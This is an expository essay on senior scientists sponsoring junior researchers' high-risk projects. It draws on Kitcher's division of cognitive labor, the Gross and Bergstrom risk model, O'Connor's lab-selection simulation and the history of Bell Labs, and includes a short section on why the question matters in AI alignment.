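# Senior researchers sponsoring junior-led long shots

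## What it means to sponsor a long shot

In research, sponsorship means that an established scientist commits some of their own standing, money or authority so that a less established one can pursue a project. It matters most for long shots, which will probably fail but would matter greatly if they worked. The senior researcher usually keeps a secure job and safer projects, while the junior researcher puts years into the long shot and bears the consequences if it fails. Versions of this arrangement appear at Bell Labs (the research arm of the old American telephone monopoly), in university laboratories, and in AI alignment mentorship programs such as MATS.

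Defenders of sponsorship say it gets work done that nobody would otherwise dare to start. Critics say juniors end up trying only the long shots that seniors like. Judging between these views requires being clear about what "risk" and "support" mean, because each word can mean several things.

### Odds and payoff

A long shot is a project that has a less than even chance of reaching its stated aim but would, if it succeeded, produce a much larger result than the same years of ordinary work. For example, a project with a 5 percent chance of a result worth 100 units to the field has the same expected value as one that is certain to produce a result worth 5, but only the first is a long shot. A foundation that backs hundreds of projects can be indifferent between the two kinds, but a doctoral student can't be, because they will finish only one or two projects before looking for a job.

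It is easy to advertise for projects with large payoffs and forget that long shots usually fail. In FQxI's *Risky Business*, the biologist Carl Bergstrom points to a document in which the European Research Council boasted that 80 percent of the projects in a program for high-risk, high-reward research had produced major advances. With a success rate that high, either the projects were never very risky or the council used the word "major" too loosely.

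Franzoni and Stephan (2021), in *Uncertainty and Risk-Taking in Science*, break a project's risk into what the work could find, how likely it is to find it, and how much the finding would be worth. Their running example is IceCube, an observatory built in the ice at the South Pole to detect neutrinos, nearly massless particles that pass through almost everything. The physicists behind it first assumed that they would find clear ice about 500 meters down. They were wrong by 1,000 meters, and an early instrument ended up in ice too full of bubbles for it to work as intended. But the team realized that the misplaced instrument was an extremely sensitive detector of supernovae, and in 2018 the finished observatory traced a neutrino to a blazar, a kind of bright and very distant galaxy. So a long shot can fail at its original aim and still produce something useful. Franzoni and Stephan add that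 most failed research does no harm beyond the loss of what went into it, which they compare to the price of a lottery ticket. For a junior researcher, much of that loss is years of work.

Many hard projects are not long shots. The Human Genome Project was enormous and expensive, with 3 billion base pairs to sequence, but when it began in 1990, the available techniques were already good enough to guarantee that it would eventually succeed. The doubt was whether it could finish in 15 years, and a working draft took ten.

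Unfashionable work is also different from a long shot. *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?* (Azoulay and Greenblatt, 2025) distinguishes the risk that a project won't work from the risk that peers will receive it badly once it is finished. It gives the example of Ignaz Semmelweis, who wanted nineteenth-century doctors to wash their hands. Little could go wrong technically, but his observations contradicted medical opinion and put his career in danger. A junior in that position may well need a senior's help, but to get a sound result heard rather than to survive years without one.

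A long shot is also different from a new idea. Azoulay and Greenblatt studied 103,164 funding cycles of the standard research grant of the US National Institutes of Health and found that novel work won renewal more often, while risky work won it less often. When they measured risk by extreme outcomes (big hits or complete failures), the riskiest tenth of grants had a renewal rate 9.5 percentage points below that of the safest tenth, or about a fifth lower. The measure is rough because it infers a project's risk from the results of its first cycle. Still, reviewers can evidently like novelty while disliking risk. Sometimes an old idea is a long shot. Franzoni and Stephan recount how James Allison kept working on an antibody treatment for cancer while clinicians doubted the whole approach and drug companies showed no interest. He shared a Nobel Prize for it in 2018.

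All of this assumes that somebody can estimate a project's odds, but often nobody can. Experts may disagree about the odds or be unable even to list the possible outcomes. They then rely on research taste, which is a researcher's judgment, before the results are in, about which problems and approaches are worth pursuing.

Taste is hard to write down, and people seem to pick it up by working next to someone who has it. The nearest thing to evidence for this is a study of 37,157 scientists and mentees by Yifang Ma, Satyam Mukherjee and Brian Uzzi, described in Kellogg Insight's *What's the Secret Ingredient to Great Mentorship?* (2020). They compared the students of mentors who looked identical on paper, except that one mentor in each group would later win a major prize. Students of the future prizewinners were almost six times as likely to become stars of their field, although they published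 less and drew fewer citations for their first ten years. Those who moved to topics different from their mentor's did best, which suggests that their advantage did not come from subject knowledge. The researchers think it came from tacit knowledge, including a feel for how to come up with questions, but they inferred this from the difference that remained after matching and did not observe anyone passing it on.

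### Sponsors, mentors, supervisors and funders

The idea of a sponsor comes from studies of careers, mostly in business. In 1985 the management scholar Kathy Kram proposed that mentors advance a junior's career in five ways: sponsorship, coaching, protection, challenging assignments and exposure (as listed in *Mentor functions and outcomes*, Ragins and Cotton, 1999). On that account, sponsorship is part of mentoring. *A reconceptualization of mentoring and sponsoring* (Friday, Friday and Green, 2004) argues instead that the two are distinct relationships, though a junior can have both at once.

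*Why Men Still Get More Promotions Than Women* (Ibarra, Carter and Silva, 2010) shows why the difference between advice and advocacy matters. It draws on a 2008 survey of more than 4,000 graduates of leading business schools, with a follow-up in 2010. More women than men reported having had a mentor, yet the men received 15 percent more promotions over the two years, and having a mentor in 2008 predicted a later promotion for men only. In interviews with 40 people at one multinational company, both sexes described good advice, but those who described a senior person going to other senior people on their behalf were mostly men. Nobody assigned these mentors at random, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but the interviews make it plain that people can get advice without advocacy.

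Schwartz, Williams and Feldman (2023) reviewed 16 studies in *Does Sponsorship Promote Equity in Career Advancement in Academic Medicine?* and found broad agreement that a sponsor provides opportunities for advancement, holds a position of influence and advocates for the junior. Only two of the studies also included protecting the junior in the sponsor's role. In an example from Cole's *Beyond mentorship* (2025), a mentor helps a junior colleague revise a manuscript, while a sponsor introduces that colleague to the editor. For Chow (2021), in *Don’t Just Mentor Women and People of Color. Sponsor Them*, sponsorship always involves a third party whose opinion of the junior the sponsor is trying to change, whereas a mentor can work entirely in private.

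A corporate sponsor who backs someone for promotion bets that the person will succeed. Chow describes sponsors who stake part of their reputation on an implicit guarantee of the junior's future performance. Nobody can honestly give that guarantee for a project that will probably fail, so the sponsor of a long shot can vouch only for the worth of the question and the competence of the person attempting it. Studies of industrial innovation describe a closer equivalent. Smith (2007), in *The politics of innovation*, uses the word "godfather" for a highly respected senior figure whose support gets a project, rather than a career, past the obstacles inside an organization.

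A sponsor of a long shot is an established researcher who commits their own standing, money or authority so that a junior can pursue it. A junior is a researcher of any age without a secure post or an established reputation, such as a forty-five-year-old engineer on a one-year fellowship in a new field.

Supervisors can assign and assess work without risking anything themselves. The consumer goods company Unilever kept supervision and sponsorship separate when it set up a sponsorship program for women. According to Ibarra and colleagues, it chose sponsors partly because they were present when the company made appointments, and some rarely met the women they spoke for. In a university, the same person commonly gives the advice, sets the project, grades it and holds the grant. This is awkward when a long shot fails, because the lab head who encouraged the student to try it must then assess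 that student.

A funder gives money without putting their own reputation behind the recipient. Schwartz and colleagues excluded purely financial sponsorship from their review for much the same reason. A grant officer who approves a fellowship and never mentions the fellow again is a funder. If the officer later defends the fellow's first year without results to a skeptical board, and risks their reputation in the field by doing so, they have begun to sponsor the fellow.

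### What each side puts in

A sponsor who gives protection stops others from punishing, interrupting or reassigning the junior while the project has no results to show. A sponsor gives credibility when people take an idea more seriously because a known researcher supports it. Funding pays for salary and equipment, and juniors with long shots have particular trouble getting it on their own because reviewers like to see preliminary results. Franzoni and Stephan write that scientists usually get around this by using money from an existing grant to produce early findings for the next proposal, but a junior who has no grant needs a senior's grant money to do so.

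Protection can also harm the junior. *Types of Mentoring Functions*, a guide from the higher-education technology association EDUCAUSE, describes protectors who take the credit or the blame for a junior in a controversy. This lowers the junior's risk, but it can smother them and keep them away from encounters that would have built their reputation.

The junior gives years of attention to one hard problem instead of building up the smaller results that a hiring committee can count. They also take a career risk, because a failure goes on their record when it contains little else. Outsiders can't easily interpret such a failure because, as Gross (2024) points out, it may mean that the researcher took a real risk or was merely lazy. Azoulay and Greenblatt found that the penalty for risky work was larger for novice investigators than for experienced ones. The sponsor loses something too, but normally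 a much smaller share of what they have. Ibarra and colleagues report that IBM Europe once tried to shift the balance with a program that counted a missed promotion as the sponsor's failure rather than the candidate's, but doctoral students don't usually get those terms.

### Hard cases for the definition

A junior researcher can have a sponsor even when the idea is someone else's. Suppose a professor gives a new student the riskiest part of the professor's own research agenda. The professor will get much of the credit if it works, but is still a sponsor if they use their reputation or resources on the student's behalf. For example, after two years without results, the professor might tell the thesis committee that the problem was a fair bet and find money for a third year. A professor who instead marks the student down for having no results is only a supervisor who has passed the risk on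 to the student.

A fellow with independent money and no senior colleague has a funder but no sponsor. The fellow may be working on an excellent long shot, and may be freer to choose it than anyone with a sponsor. But if the work fails, the fellow has no respected person who watched it and can say that it failed for good reasons.

A famous co-author who joins when the paper is finished is sponsoring its claim rather than the project, which got done without them. The career literature might still count this as sponsorship. Chow counts Bill Gates's public praise for Khan Academy, the online education site, even though Gates did not know its founder. Timing matters more for a long shot, because by the time the paper exists, the junior has already taken the risk alone, and the famous name helps to sell a success. The co-author may still be risking a good deal of standing if the result is correct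 but unwelcome, as Semmelweis's was. A promise made at the start ("if this works, I will put my name to it") would be different, because the junior could act on it.

The senior who permits a project but would not defend it is the hardest to classify, because the junior sees no difference from having a sponsor until somebody objects. Until then, the junior has the time and the desk, and nobody interferes. Chow thinks a sponsor stands to lose the most when defending a junior, and gives the example of Kenneth Frazier, later the chief executive of Merck. When he was a lawyer in Philadelphia, a client wanted him off a case because of his race, and the senior partner told the client to take its business elsewhere. A senior who would have quietly reassigned him was never a sponsor, however friendly they had been. Permission has some value while no one is attacking the project, but long shots go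 years without results, and somebody usually asks what the junior has been doing. A junior who wants to know in advance can at least find out whether the senior has ever spoken up for the project to anyone else.

### Why the question is pressing in AI alignment

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, and to detect when they don't. Researchers train models and examine the computations inside them, construct situations in which a model could deceive its overseers, and write mathematics about idealized agents. They disagree about which of these approaches will work for much more capable systems, and they can't settle this by experiment because those systems don't exist yet. A project's worth can therefore stay in dispute even after it is finished. The field relies heavily on the taste of experienced researchers where older sciences use agreed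 tests, and there are few such researchers, partly because the field is young. A junior researcher whose idea appeals to none of the available seniors may have nowhere to take it, whereas a chemist whose idea doesn't interest one department can try several others. The junior also has little evidence for judging whether the seniors have seen a real flaw or simply have different taste.

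## The argument for dividing the risk between seniors and juniors

The case for having juniors carry out long shots under a senior's sponsorship combines ideas from the philosophy of science and the economics of contracts. It has five premises:

1. A field gains from more long shots than researchers will choose when each looks after their own career.
2. A senior who backs many projects can absorb failures that would end one junior's career.
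3. Juniors have the time and the fresh skills that long shots need.
4. A senior who is close to the work can tell bad luck from idleness.
5. The senior does in fact make good what the junior loses when a project fails.

If premises 1 to 4 hold and premise 5 fails, the arrangement may still be good for the field, but it leaves the juniors worse off.

### Why individuals choose too few long shots

The philosopher Philip Kitcher gave the best-known argument for spreading researchers over rival approaches in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990). He asked how a ruler with complete control over the scientific workforce would distribute it. He imagined chemists in 1787 choosing between the old phlogiston theory of burning and Lavoisier's new chemistry. If one experiment shifted the evidence from 51–49 for the old theory to 51–49 against it, and every chemist followed the better-supported theory,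 the whole profession would change sides almost at once. The ruler would rather keep some chemists on each theory while the evidence was so close.

Kitcher thinks this can hold even when one approach is clearly worse. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists seemed to have shown that no force could be large enough to move the continents. A few geologists, most notably Alexander du Toit, kept working on continental drift anyway. Kitcher claims only that geology was better off because somebody persisted, not that du Toit was reasonable to do so.

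He then worked out the mathematics for a simpler case, in which chemists want the structure of an important molecule and can use either X-ray photographs or guesswork with toy models. Everyone agrees that X-rays give an individual the better chance. If *n* people use a method, its chance of success is *p*(1 − e^(−*kn*)), where *k* measures how quickly the chance rises as people join. The chance rises quickly at first and then levels off toward a ceiling *p*. If there are *N* chemists in total, and the better and worse methods have ceilings p₁ and p₂, the best number of chemists to assign to the better method is (*kN* + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / (2*k*).

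For example, suppose there are 100 chemists, the ceilings are 60 percent for X-rays and 30 percent for models, and *k* is 0.1. Thirty people are enough to bring either method to about 95 percent of its ceiling. Kitcher assumes for simplicity that the two methods can't both succeed, so their chances add up. If all 100 chemists use X-rays, they have a 60 percent chance of finding the structure. If about 53 use X-rays and 47 build models, they have an 89 percent chance. Those 47 people would have added less than half a percentage point to the X-ray method's chance.

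A small field has less reason than a large one to divide its researchers between methods. With the same *k* and only ten chemists, the formula assigns everyone to the better method unless the other is at least 37 percent as promising. So Kitcher's argument doesn't justify every long shot.

Kitcher also found that selfish scientists can spread themselves across methods without anyone directing them. Suppose the discoverer wins a prize, and everyone using the successful method is equally likely to be the discoverer. A method then becomes less attractive as it gets crowded, so some people switch to the other one. In the example, the chemists settle at about 68 on X-rays and 32 on models, and their chance of success is within one percentage point of the best possible. If scientists divide themselves this well out of ambition alone, it isn't obvious why a field needs sponsors.

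One reason to divide the risk is that some methods achieve very little until enough people work on them. No researcher gains by being the only one to leave the popular method, so everyone stays. Kitcher's remedy was a laboratory director whose graduate students all switch methods when the director does. This resembles sponsorship, although the students in his example have no say.

Another reason is that nobody in Kitcher's race has a safe option. With 100 chemists and one prize, each has less than a 1 percent chance of winning whichever method they use. Kitcher's scientists care about their chance of the prize, and he doesn't consider how the losers earn a living. A junior researcher, however, usually chooses between a long shot and ordinary work that will probably produce some papers and perhaps a job.

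A forum post, *Research Motivations and “The Division of Cognitive Labor”*, objects that sensible truth-seekers would suspend judgment and look into both theories rather than all rush to the one with 51 percent of the evidence. A neglected theory might even attract them because it left more to discover. This seems right about many scientists, and it weakens Kitcher's claim that high-minded researchers would all choose the same theory. But a junior who pursues a neglected theory out of curiosity still needs another job when the project ends.

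The evidence suggests that careers push researchers away from risk. *The geography of novel and atypical research* (2025) reports that Reinhilde Veugelers and colleagues found that applicants to the European Research Council with a record of risky research were less likely to win funding. This held for both early-career researchers and researchers with highly cited papers. It fits the penalty for risky grants that Azoulay and Greenblatt found in the United States. According to *Beyond Algorithms* (2026), an opinion paper on medical imaging, many early-career researchers see problems in their field's standard tests, but they get clearer rewards for improving a score on those tests than for questioning them.

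Premise 1 therefore looks right as a claim about direction, but researchers can't use it to work out how many long shots their field should run, because Kitcher's formula requires odds they usually don't know.

### Ten juniors with a 10 percent chance each

Suppose a senior sponsors ten juniors, each with a 10 percent chance of success. The chance that all ten fail is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 percent. So the senior has about a 65 percent chance of at least one success, while each junior still has a 90 percent chance of failure.

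Economists commonly assume that employers can bear more risk than workers because an employer may have contracts with several workers, while each worker has only one (Gross and Bergstrom 2024, *Rationalizing risk aversion in science*). Even a junior who managed two long shots in a row, each with a 10 percent chance of success, would have an 81 percent chance of failing at both.

A senior can't spread the risk as widely as a large funder can. A sponsor with three juniors has only a 27 percent chance of at least one success, and it takes 29 juniors to reach 95 percent. These figures also assume that the projects succeed or fail independently, but if all ten juniors rely on the same mistaken idea, they will all fail.

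The senior can absorb failures only if others judge the portfolio by its total result. If the department asks about each unsuccessful student separately, the senior loses much of this advantage.

Backing ten projects makes the senior's result more predictable without making any junior safer. On average, one project succeeds and nine fail. To insure the juniors, the senior would have to use some of the proceeds from the success to support the other nine. Money can be shared this way, but most of the benefit of the discovery can't, because the successful junior gets the first authorship and the job offers, and giving the other nine a share of the credit would be dishonest. The senior can offer them another year's salary, a place on a different project or a convincing recommendation. Premise 2 shows that a senior may have the means to do this, but not that the senior will.

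### Whether juniors bring more time and newer skills

The best evidence for pairing juniors with seniors comes from biomedicine. In *Age and the Trying Out of New Ideas*, Packalen and Bhattacharya (2019) analyzed the text of 20 million articles and found that younger researchers built on new ideas more often than older ones. The teams most likely to do so had a young first author, usually the person who did most of the work, and a more experienced last author, usually the senior member of the team.

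This matches the division of labor that defenders of sponsorship envision, but a new idea is not necessarily a long shot. BioEd Online points out that the method measures willingness to take up new ideas, which other people may have proposed, rather than creativity. The newest scientists were also an exception to the pattern. The University of Konstanz's *The Younger, the More Innovative?* describes the seniors who supervised younger scientists as more likely to publish in "hot areas". Such areas are already crowded, so these juniors may have been keeping up with their field more often than they were attempting neglected problems.

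Some evidence suggests that newcomers to a field are cautious rather than fearless. *How Are Academic Age, Productivity and Collaboration Related to Citing Behavior* found that people who had just entered a field cited somewhat older work than others did, in every field it examined except robotics. It suggests they do this because they depend on senior gatekeepers and, more importantly, need to show that they know the foundations. They may therefore have fresh skills but be reluctant to use them on unusual ideas.

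Youth may not be the reason scientists do their best work early. Tripodi, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Tenure and Research Trajectories*, followed 12,611 faculty members at American universities for five years before and after tenure, the promotion to a permanent job. Their most cited paper in those years tended to come before tenure. In comparison groups of researchers outside the tenure system, that paper could fall anywhere in the sequence. This suggests that the approaching tenure decision, rather than age, concentrates researchers' efforts.

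The same pressure makes it misleading to say that juniors have time. They may have more hours a week for research than a department head does, but they have fewer years before their results are evaluated. Tripodi and colleagues found that publication rates rose steeply before tenure and typically peaked the year before it, which suggests that researchers don't feel free to spend six years on one problem. Premise 3 is most plausible when a project needs new techniques and uninterrupted work, and the sponsor can delay the junior's evaluation.

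### How a sponsor can tell bad luck from idleness

Gross and Bergstrom built a mathematical model of what happens when the people who hand out rewards can't tell whether a researcher who failed took a sensible risk or was idle. In the model, the scientific community decides how much money, prestige and security each kind of result brings. Each researcher then privately chooses how risky a project to attempt and how hard to work.

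Riskier projects are more likely to produce unpublishable results, but their publishable results are more valuable on average. Greater effort makes good results more likely, but researchers dislike exerting it. They also dislike having an uncertain livelihood, though they don't mind scientific risk in itself.

If the community rewarded everyone equally whatever happened, nobody would have a reason to work, so it has to reward a publication more than a failure. But this also encourages safe work, because a researcher with a risky project is more likely to get the lower reward. The community can counteract this by giving very large rewards for major discoveries. But those rewards make researchers' livelihoods even more uncertain, and researchers set the rewards themselves, so in the model they settle for more equal rewards and more cautious science.

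The difficulty is that an unpublishable result is evidence of both desirable risk-taking and undesirable low effort, since both make failure more likely. In the simpler version of Gross and Bergstrom's model, risk and effort each run from 0 to 1, and the chance of a publishable result is effort × (1 − risk). A researcher who works at full effort on a project with a risk of 0.5 fails 50 percent of the time. One who works half as hard on a project with a risk of 0.1 fails 55 percent of the time, so someone who sees only the failure can hardly tell the two apart.

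In Gross and Bergstrom's numerical example, the average value of a published result equals the risk taken, so a researcher's average productivity is effort × risk × (1 − risk). Productivity is highest, at 0.25, when effort is 1 and risk is 0.5. The researcher's satisfaction from a wage is its square root, so each addition to the wage matters less than the one before. Full effort lowers satisfaction by 0.1. Under the rewards the community would choose for itself, effort and risk-taking both fall, and productivity is about 0.203, nearly a fifth below the maximum.

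Researchers in this example play safe because a better chance of earning something is worth more to them than a larger prize. If the community paid each researcher the value of whatever they published, a researcher would do best by choosing a risk of one third instead of one half, and productivity would fall to about 0.22. The community's preferred rewards protect livelihoods better than this payment scheme would, but they reduce productivity further.

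If the community can see effort, the problem disappears. It can fully insure researchers by paying 0.25 to everyone who does the agreed work, including those whose projects fail, because somebody who worked hard and failed was unlucky. Each researcher gets a satisfaction of √0.25 − 0.1 = 0.4, which is more than they could get under any scheme with hidden effort, and productivity returns to 0.25. The community doesn't need to see how risky each project was, because researchers have no reason to avoid risk when the wage is the same after a success or a failure.

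This is the theoretical case for having a sponsor close to the work. A senior who discusses the problem with a junior every week and sees the abandoned attempts knows much that a hiring committee doesn't. The senior can also tell whether the junior worked on the project properly without estimating its odds exactly.

But Gross and Bergstrom give a reason why an ordinary academic supervisor can't solve the problem this way. They accept that bosses and colleagues can see effort, but they think academic supervisors mostly reward people according to what the scientific community thinks of their work, not their own judgment of it. A supervisor may know that a student worked hard and still have no job to offer. Seeing effort helps only if the sponsor also controls rewards or can persuade the people who do.

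The model is also limited because it treats all researchers as alike and gives each one project, whereas real researchers can combine risky projects with safer ones. Gross and Bergstrom's proof that hidden effort reduces risk-taking covers only the case where effort affects just the chance of publication, though a more realistic numerical version gave the same result. They also don't test how well seniors judge effort. A lab head can see whether experiments are running, but it may be hard to tell whether a junior has spent six months thinking about a proof or avoiding it. Premise 4 is reasonable where the senior follows the work in detail, but doubtful where they meet the junior once a term.

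### Does the senior make good the loss?

There is little direct evidence about what happens to juniors after failed long shots. The nearest evidence concerns retractions, in which a journal withdraws a published paper. *The Reverse Matthew Effect* (Jin, Jones and colleagues, 2018) examined how blame for a retraction is divided among the members of a team. The study used retractions from 1993 to 2009, concentrated on authors with only one retraction, and excluded cases where the authors had reported the error themselves. It compared citations to each author's earlier papers with citations to similar papers by other people.

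Eminent authors lost few or no citations to their earlier work, while less established authors lost a substantial number, and lost more when they had an eminent coauthor. Jin and colleagues suggest that when readers don't know who made the mistake, they suspect the less established author because they already have good reason to trust the eminent one.

An earlier study by Pierre Azoulay and colleagues found almost the opposite, that eminent scientists could suffer especially harsh penalties for fraud or misconduct. As Jin and colleagues explain, that study mostly followed the lead scientist, in cases where it was usually obvious who was responsible. Their own result applies when outsiders can't tell who was responsible, and it leaves out the most junior researchers, because someone with no earlier papers has no citations to lose.

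Unlike a retraction, a failed long shot may involve no error and may not even produce a paper. But a hiring committee still has to guess why a project with a famous senior produced nothing. If it reasons as the readers of retracted papers seem to, it may assume that the senior's idea was good and the junior couldn't carry it out. A well-known sponsor who stays silent could then leave the junior worse off than an unknown one would. To make up for this, the sponsor has to explain the failure to people who can offer the junior opportunities.

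Continued pay may not be enough either. *Funding Landscape of Early-Career Scientists* (2026) surveyed 30 space scientists about their careers. Large team awards can support juniors and allow ambitious research, but several respondents worried that with fewer small grants to lead, juniors would find it harder to become scientific leaders. Jacob Bortnik, a professor interviewed for the same project, said a researcher in that position becomes more like an employee. A sponsor who moves a junior from a failed project to somebody else's has protected the junior's salary, but the junior may still have lost the chance to lead a project of their own.

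Premise 5 is the weakest part of the argument. Having a portfolio or seeing a junior's effort doesn't make a senior compensate anyone. Some seniors surely do, but a junior can't infer that a senior will compensate them just because the senior could.

### Which laboratories leave descendants

When only some laboratories sponsor long shots, whether the practice spreads depends partly on whose students go on to run laboratories. The philosopher Cailin O'Connor simulated this process in *The Natural Selection of Conservative Science* (2019). Her simulated community has 100 laboratories, each either cautious or risk-taking. A cautious laboratory succeeds 80 percent of the time and earns one unit of credit for each success. A risk-taking laboratory succeeds less often but earns between 2 and 20 units for each success, depending on the simulation. Success rates vary among risk-taking laboratories,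 and roughly a quarter to a half of them never succeed.

In each round, every laboratory attempts a project. The simulation then picks some laboratories at random and closes the oldest of them. It picks another random group, and the laboratory with the most credit in that group produces a new one, which represents a student setting up on their own. Students keep their advisor's approach to risk. O'Connor ran the simulation 1,000 times for each setting, with 1,000 rounds in each run.

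In one set of simulations, risk-taking took over as often as caution, even though a risk-taking laboratory earned 0.5 units per round on average and a cautious one earned 0.8. This happened because only the laboratories with the most credit produce successors, and the few very successful risk-takers have more credit than anyone else. Harsher competition helped risk-taking for the same reason. O'Connor warns against reading too much into this, because the simulation leaves out the pressure on young researchers to publish quickly.

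The advantage depends on whether students can repeat their advisor's success. A student of an economist who models household bargaining can build another such model, but a student of Einstein probably can't produce another theory of relativity. O'Connor therefore varied the chance that a risk-taker's students inherited their advisor's success rate instead of drawing a new one. When risky successes earned seven units and students rarely inherited the rate, cautious laboratories usually took over. Risk-taking became more common as the chance of inheriting the rate rose. With very large rewards, risk-taking could still take over when students inherited only the willingness to take risks.

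So a sponsor who wants to change a field has to teach juniors something they can use repeatedly, such as a technique. Research taste might also qualify, if it explains the advantage that students of future prizewinners have. A junior who succeeds at one long shot by luck and learns nothing repeatable will later run a laboratory whose students have no better odds than anyone else's.

O'Connor uses her simulation to show what could happen, not to measure any real field. Even so, it shows why the spread of risky research is poor evidence that juniors are getting a fair deal. Risk-taking can come to dominate a field because a few very successful risk-takers train many successors, even though most train none. The process gives nothing to the rest, so a field could become bolder even if premise 5 were false.

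### Should secure seniors take the long shots themselves?

An alternative to sponsorship is to give the long shots to people with permanent jobs and leave the safer projects to juniors. A tenured professor can fail for five years and keep a salary, and is already known, so people will listen if the project works. Job security exists partly to let scholars take such risks. And if the person who chooses the gamble also bears the loss, nobody has to decide whether a junior was unlucky or idle, and no junior has to trust a sponsor to look after them later.

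Dividing the risk might also suit seniors who are cautious for good reasons. O'Connor cites Adrian Currie's point that laboratory heads may avoid risky projects to protect the students and postdoctoral researchers who work for them. These seniors might still be willing to risk their own time.

Seniors already do some of this. Tripodi and colleagues found that about two thirds of faculty took up at least one new topic in the five years after tenure. Their papers became more likely to combine earlier work in unusual ways and less likely to be among the most cited 5 percent in their subfield, roughly as one would expect if they were taking more risks. But novelty rose gradually, with no sharp break at tenure, and the study can't show that tenure caused the change. Nearly all the faculty also continued at least one old topic, so they were adding new projects to established ones rather than depending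 entirely on a long shot.

Defenders of sponsorship can reply that seniors don't have enough time to attempt all the long shots worth trying. A professor with a laboratory, a teaching load and administrative duties might manage one serious gamble but could sponsor several juniors. In laboratory sciences, students and postdoctoral researchers would often have to carry out the professor's own gamble anyway, and they wouldn't be protected if it produced nothing just because it was called the senior's project.

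There is also some evidence that juniors respond more to support. In the European Research Council study, early-career researchers who won grants became more likely to do risky work than unsuccessful applicants. The study found no sign of this effect among advanced researchers. This counts against relying on secure seniors, but it supports funding juniors directly at least as much as it supports sponsorship.

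The reply that juniors have less to lose is less convincing, because it overlooks their income. *On the Process of Becoming a Great Scientist* gives the example of Einstein, who did his most creative work as an unknown patent clerk with no scientific reputation to protect. But Einstein's job at the patent office also gave him an income that didn't depend on his physics. A doctoral student or a researcher on a short contract usually has little reputation at stake but no separate source of income.

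The reply that seniors lack time for long shots is strong in biology or chemistry, where projects need a team, but much weaker in mathematics, where a secure senior can attempt one alone. Tripodi and colleagues found that publication rates in mathematics fell substantially after tenure. Some of those professors may have moved to harder problems and others may have been working less, but publication records don't distinguish between the two.

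## Protection: how Bell Labs shielded researchers and what limited them

A junior researcher whose long shot has produced no results may face a bad review, an early end to their contract, demands for quarterly progress reports or a move to safer work. A sponsor protects the researcher by preventing these.

Most Bell Labs researchers had more protection than freedom, although people remember the lab for its freedom. Their position was closer to that of an engineer whose manager tells her to find a better material for a switch and then defends her through four years of failed samples. A doctoral student who can choose any topic, but loses their stipend if they have no paper by the third year, has freedom without protection.

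### How Bell Labs could afford to wait

Until 1984, Bell Labs was part of a regulated monopoly on American telephone service. Riordan (2010) reports in *Resuscitating industrial research without monopoly money* that a few pennies of every dollar spent on toll calls went to research and development. Most of this was development. Noll (2015), an engineer who worked there in the 1960s, writes in *Memories* that the formal research area had about 6 percent of the staff, or roughly 850 of the 14,000 people employed in 1965. All research cost about 0.3 percent of the telephone system's revenue, so the company could easily afford to let a few hundred people fail for a long time.

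The steadiness of the money mattered as well as the amount. John Pierce, a researcher and manager at Bell Labs for 35 years, argues in his biographical memoir *Mervin Joe Kelly* that a company providing a service can support research more reliably than a manufacturer whose sales go up and down. Kelly, who became the Labs' director of research in 1936 and later its president, still had to fight for his budget. He twice handed his resignation to the president of AT&T, the parent company, because he thought important work was short of funds, and both times he got the money.

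Kelly also insisted that scientists should manage scientists. He thought only an expert in research could set its programs and salaries wisely, and he was proud that all four presidents of Bell Labs up to then had doctorates and had done research. A manager with that background can judge whether an experiment that has failed for a year was a good one, which helps with the problem of hidden effort. Kelly left budgets, workshops and typing to a separate professional staff so researchers and their managers could concentrate on the science.

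Kelly called research "non-scheduled" work, and he included the first demonstrations of new kinds of devices in it because nobody could predict when they would succeed. Only later development had a timetable. This arrangement also kept successful researchers from being pulled into development. After William Shockley's group demonstrated the first transistor in 1947, Kelly gave another manager the job of turning it into a product, according to Invention & Technology's *What Made Bell Labs Great*. Shockley stayed in research and came up with a sturdier kind of transistor two years later.

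Some managers had to protect researchers from Kelly himself, who had a frightening temper. Pierce repeats Oliver Buckley's remark that when Kelly became director of research, the people placed directly under him were those who could take his personality and so shield everyone below them.

Researchers at Bell Labs didn't have to apply for outside grants. They mainly had to satisfy managers who could watch a project develop, whereas a university scientist has to persuade strangers that a project will work before starting it. The managers' standard was still demanding: one head of research said he judged a scientist by asking whether the field was his and whether other people were thinking with his thoughts. Nobody can meet that standard in a year, so managers who used it had to be patient, but it did little to protect someone whose project never worked.

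Gilliam writes in *How did places like Bell Labs know how to ask the right questions?* that basic researchers had bosses who advised them more than they assigned them tasks. When Pierce became a manager, he spent much of his time dropping in on colleagues unannounced to ask how their work was going. Applied researchers and development engineers, who made up most of the staff, usually had ordinary bosses and assigned projects.

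### A long leash and a narrow fence

Gilliam describes the researchers as having a "long leash, but a narrow fence". They could take their time and find their own problems, but the problems were supposed to have some bearing on the telephone business. James Fisk, who also became president of Bell Labs, estimated that out of a thousand scientific problems, a hundred or so would be interesting and only one or two would be truly rewarding to both science and the company. He wanted researchers to feel personally responsible for picking those one or two, so that managers would rarely have to give orders.

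Pierce found the freedom hard to bear when he arrived in 1936. His managers told him to do research on vacuum tubes, suggested one person he might visit, and otherwise left him alone. He didn't know what to do, and later called this treatment "close to cruel and unusual punishment". He guessed that for every person who needs more freedom, ten need more help in finding their way. He eventually found problems to work on by talking to colleagues, who needed better tubes for amplifiers and later for radar.

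Gilliam thinks the system worked exactly as it should here. But Pierce was unusually able, and went on to do pioneering work on communications satellites. A new hire who spent two years failing to find a problem would probably not have been asked for an oral history, so we are less likely to hear about such cases. Leaving junior researchers alone protects them from interference but doesn't help them choose a project, and inexperienced researchers can easily waste the time a sponsor has won for them.

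The firmest rule at Bell Labs was that researchers could not refuse a colleague who asked for help. In one sense this reduced their protection, because colleagues could interrupt them at any time. But it also brought them new problems to work on from the people who made and ran the equipment. And it probably made failure easier to survive, since a physicist whose own experiment was going nowhere could still have fixed several colleagues' experiments.

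Researchers whose work fell outside the company's business had much less protection. In 1932, Karl Jansky was looking for the sources of static in transatlantic radiotelephone calls and found that some of it came from interstellar space. This discovery began radio astronomy. Although the work was succeeding, management barred him from continuing because it had nothing to do with telephones. His managers would more readily have tolerated a lack of results on a relevant problem.

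A few years earlier, Clinton Davisson had needed to persuade management to let him study whether electrons behave as waves, a project that won him a Nobel Prize in 1937. In 1938, Kelly loosened the rules by letting a small group that included Shockley choose its own problems within the physics of semiconductors. Kelly told his superiors not to expect immediate results. Only a few people had this privilege, and many others never felt especially free. In 1954, *Business Week* called the freedom at Bell Labs partly "illusory", because the company chose people who would want to do what it needed without being told.

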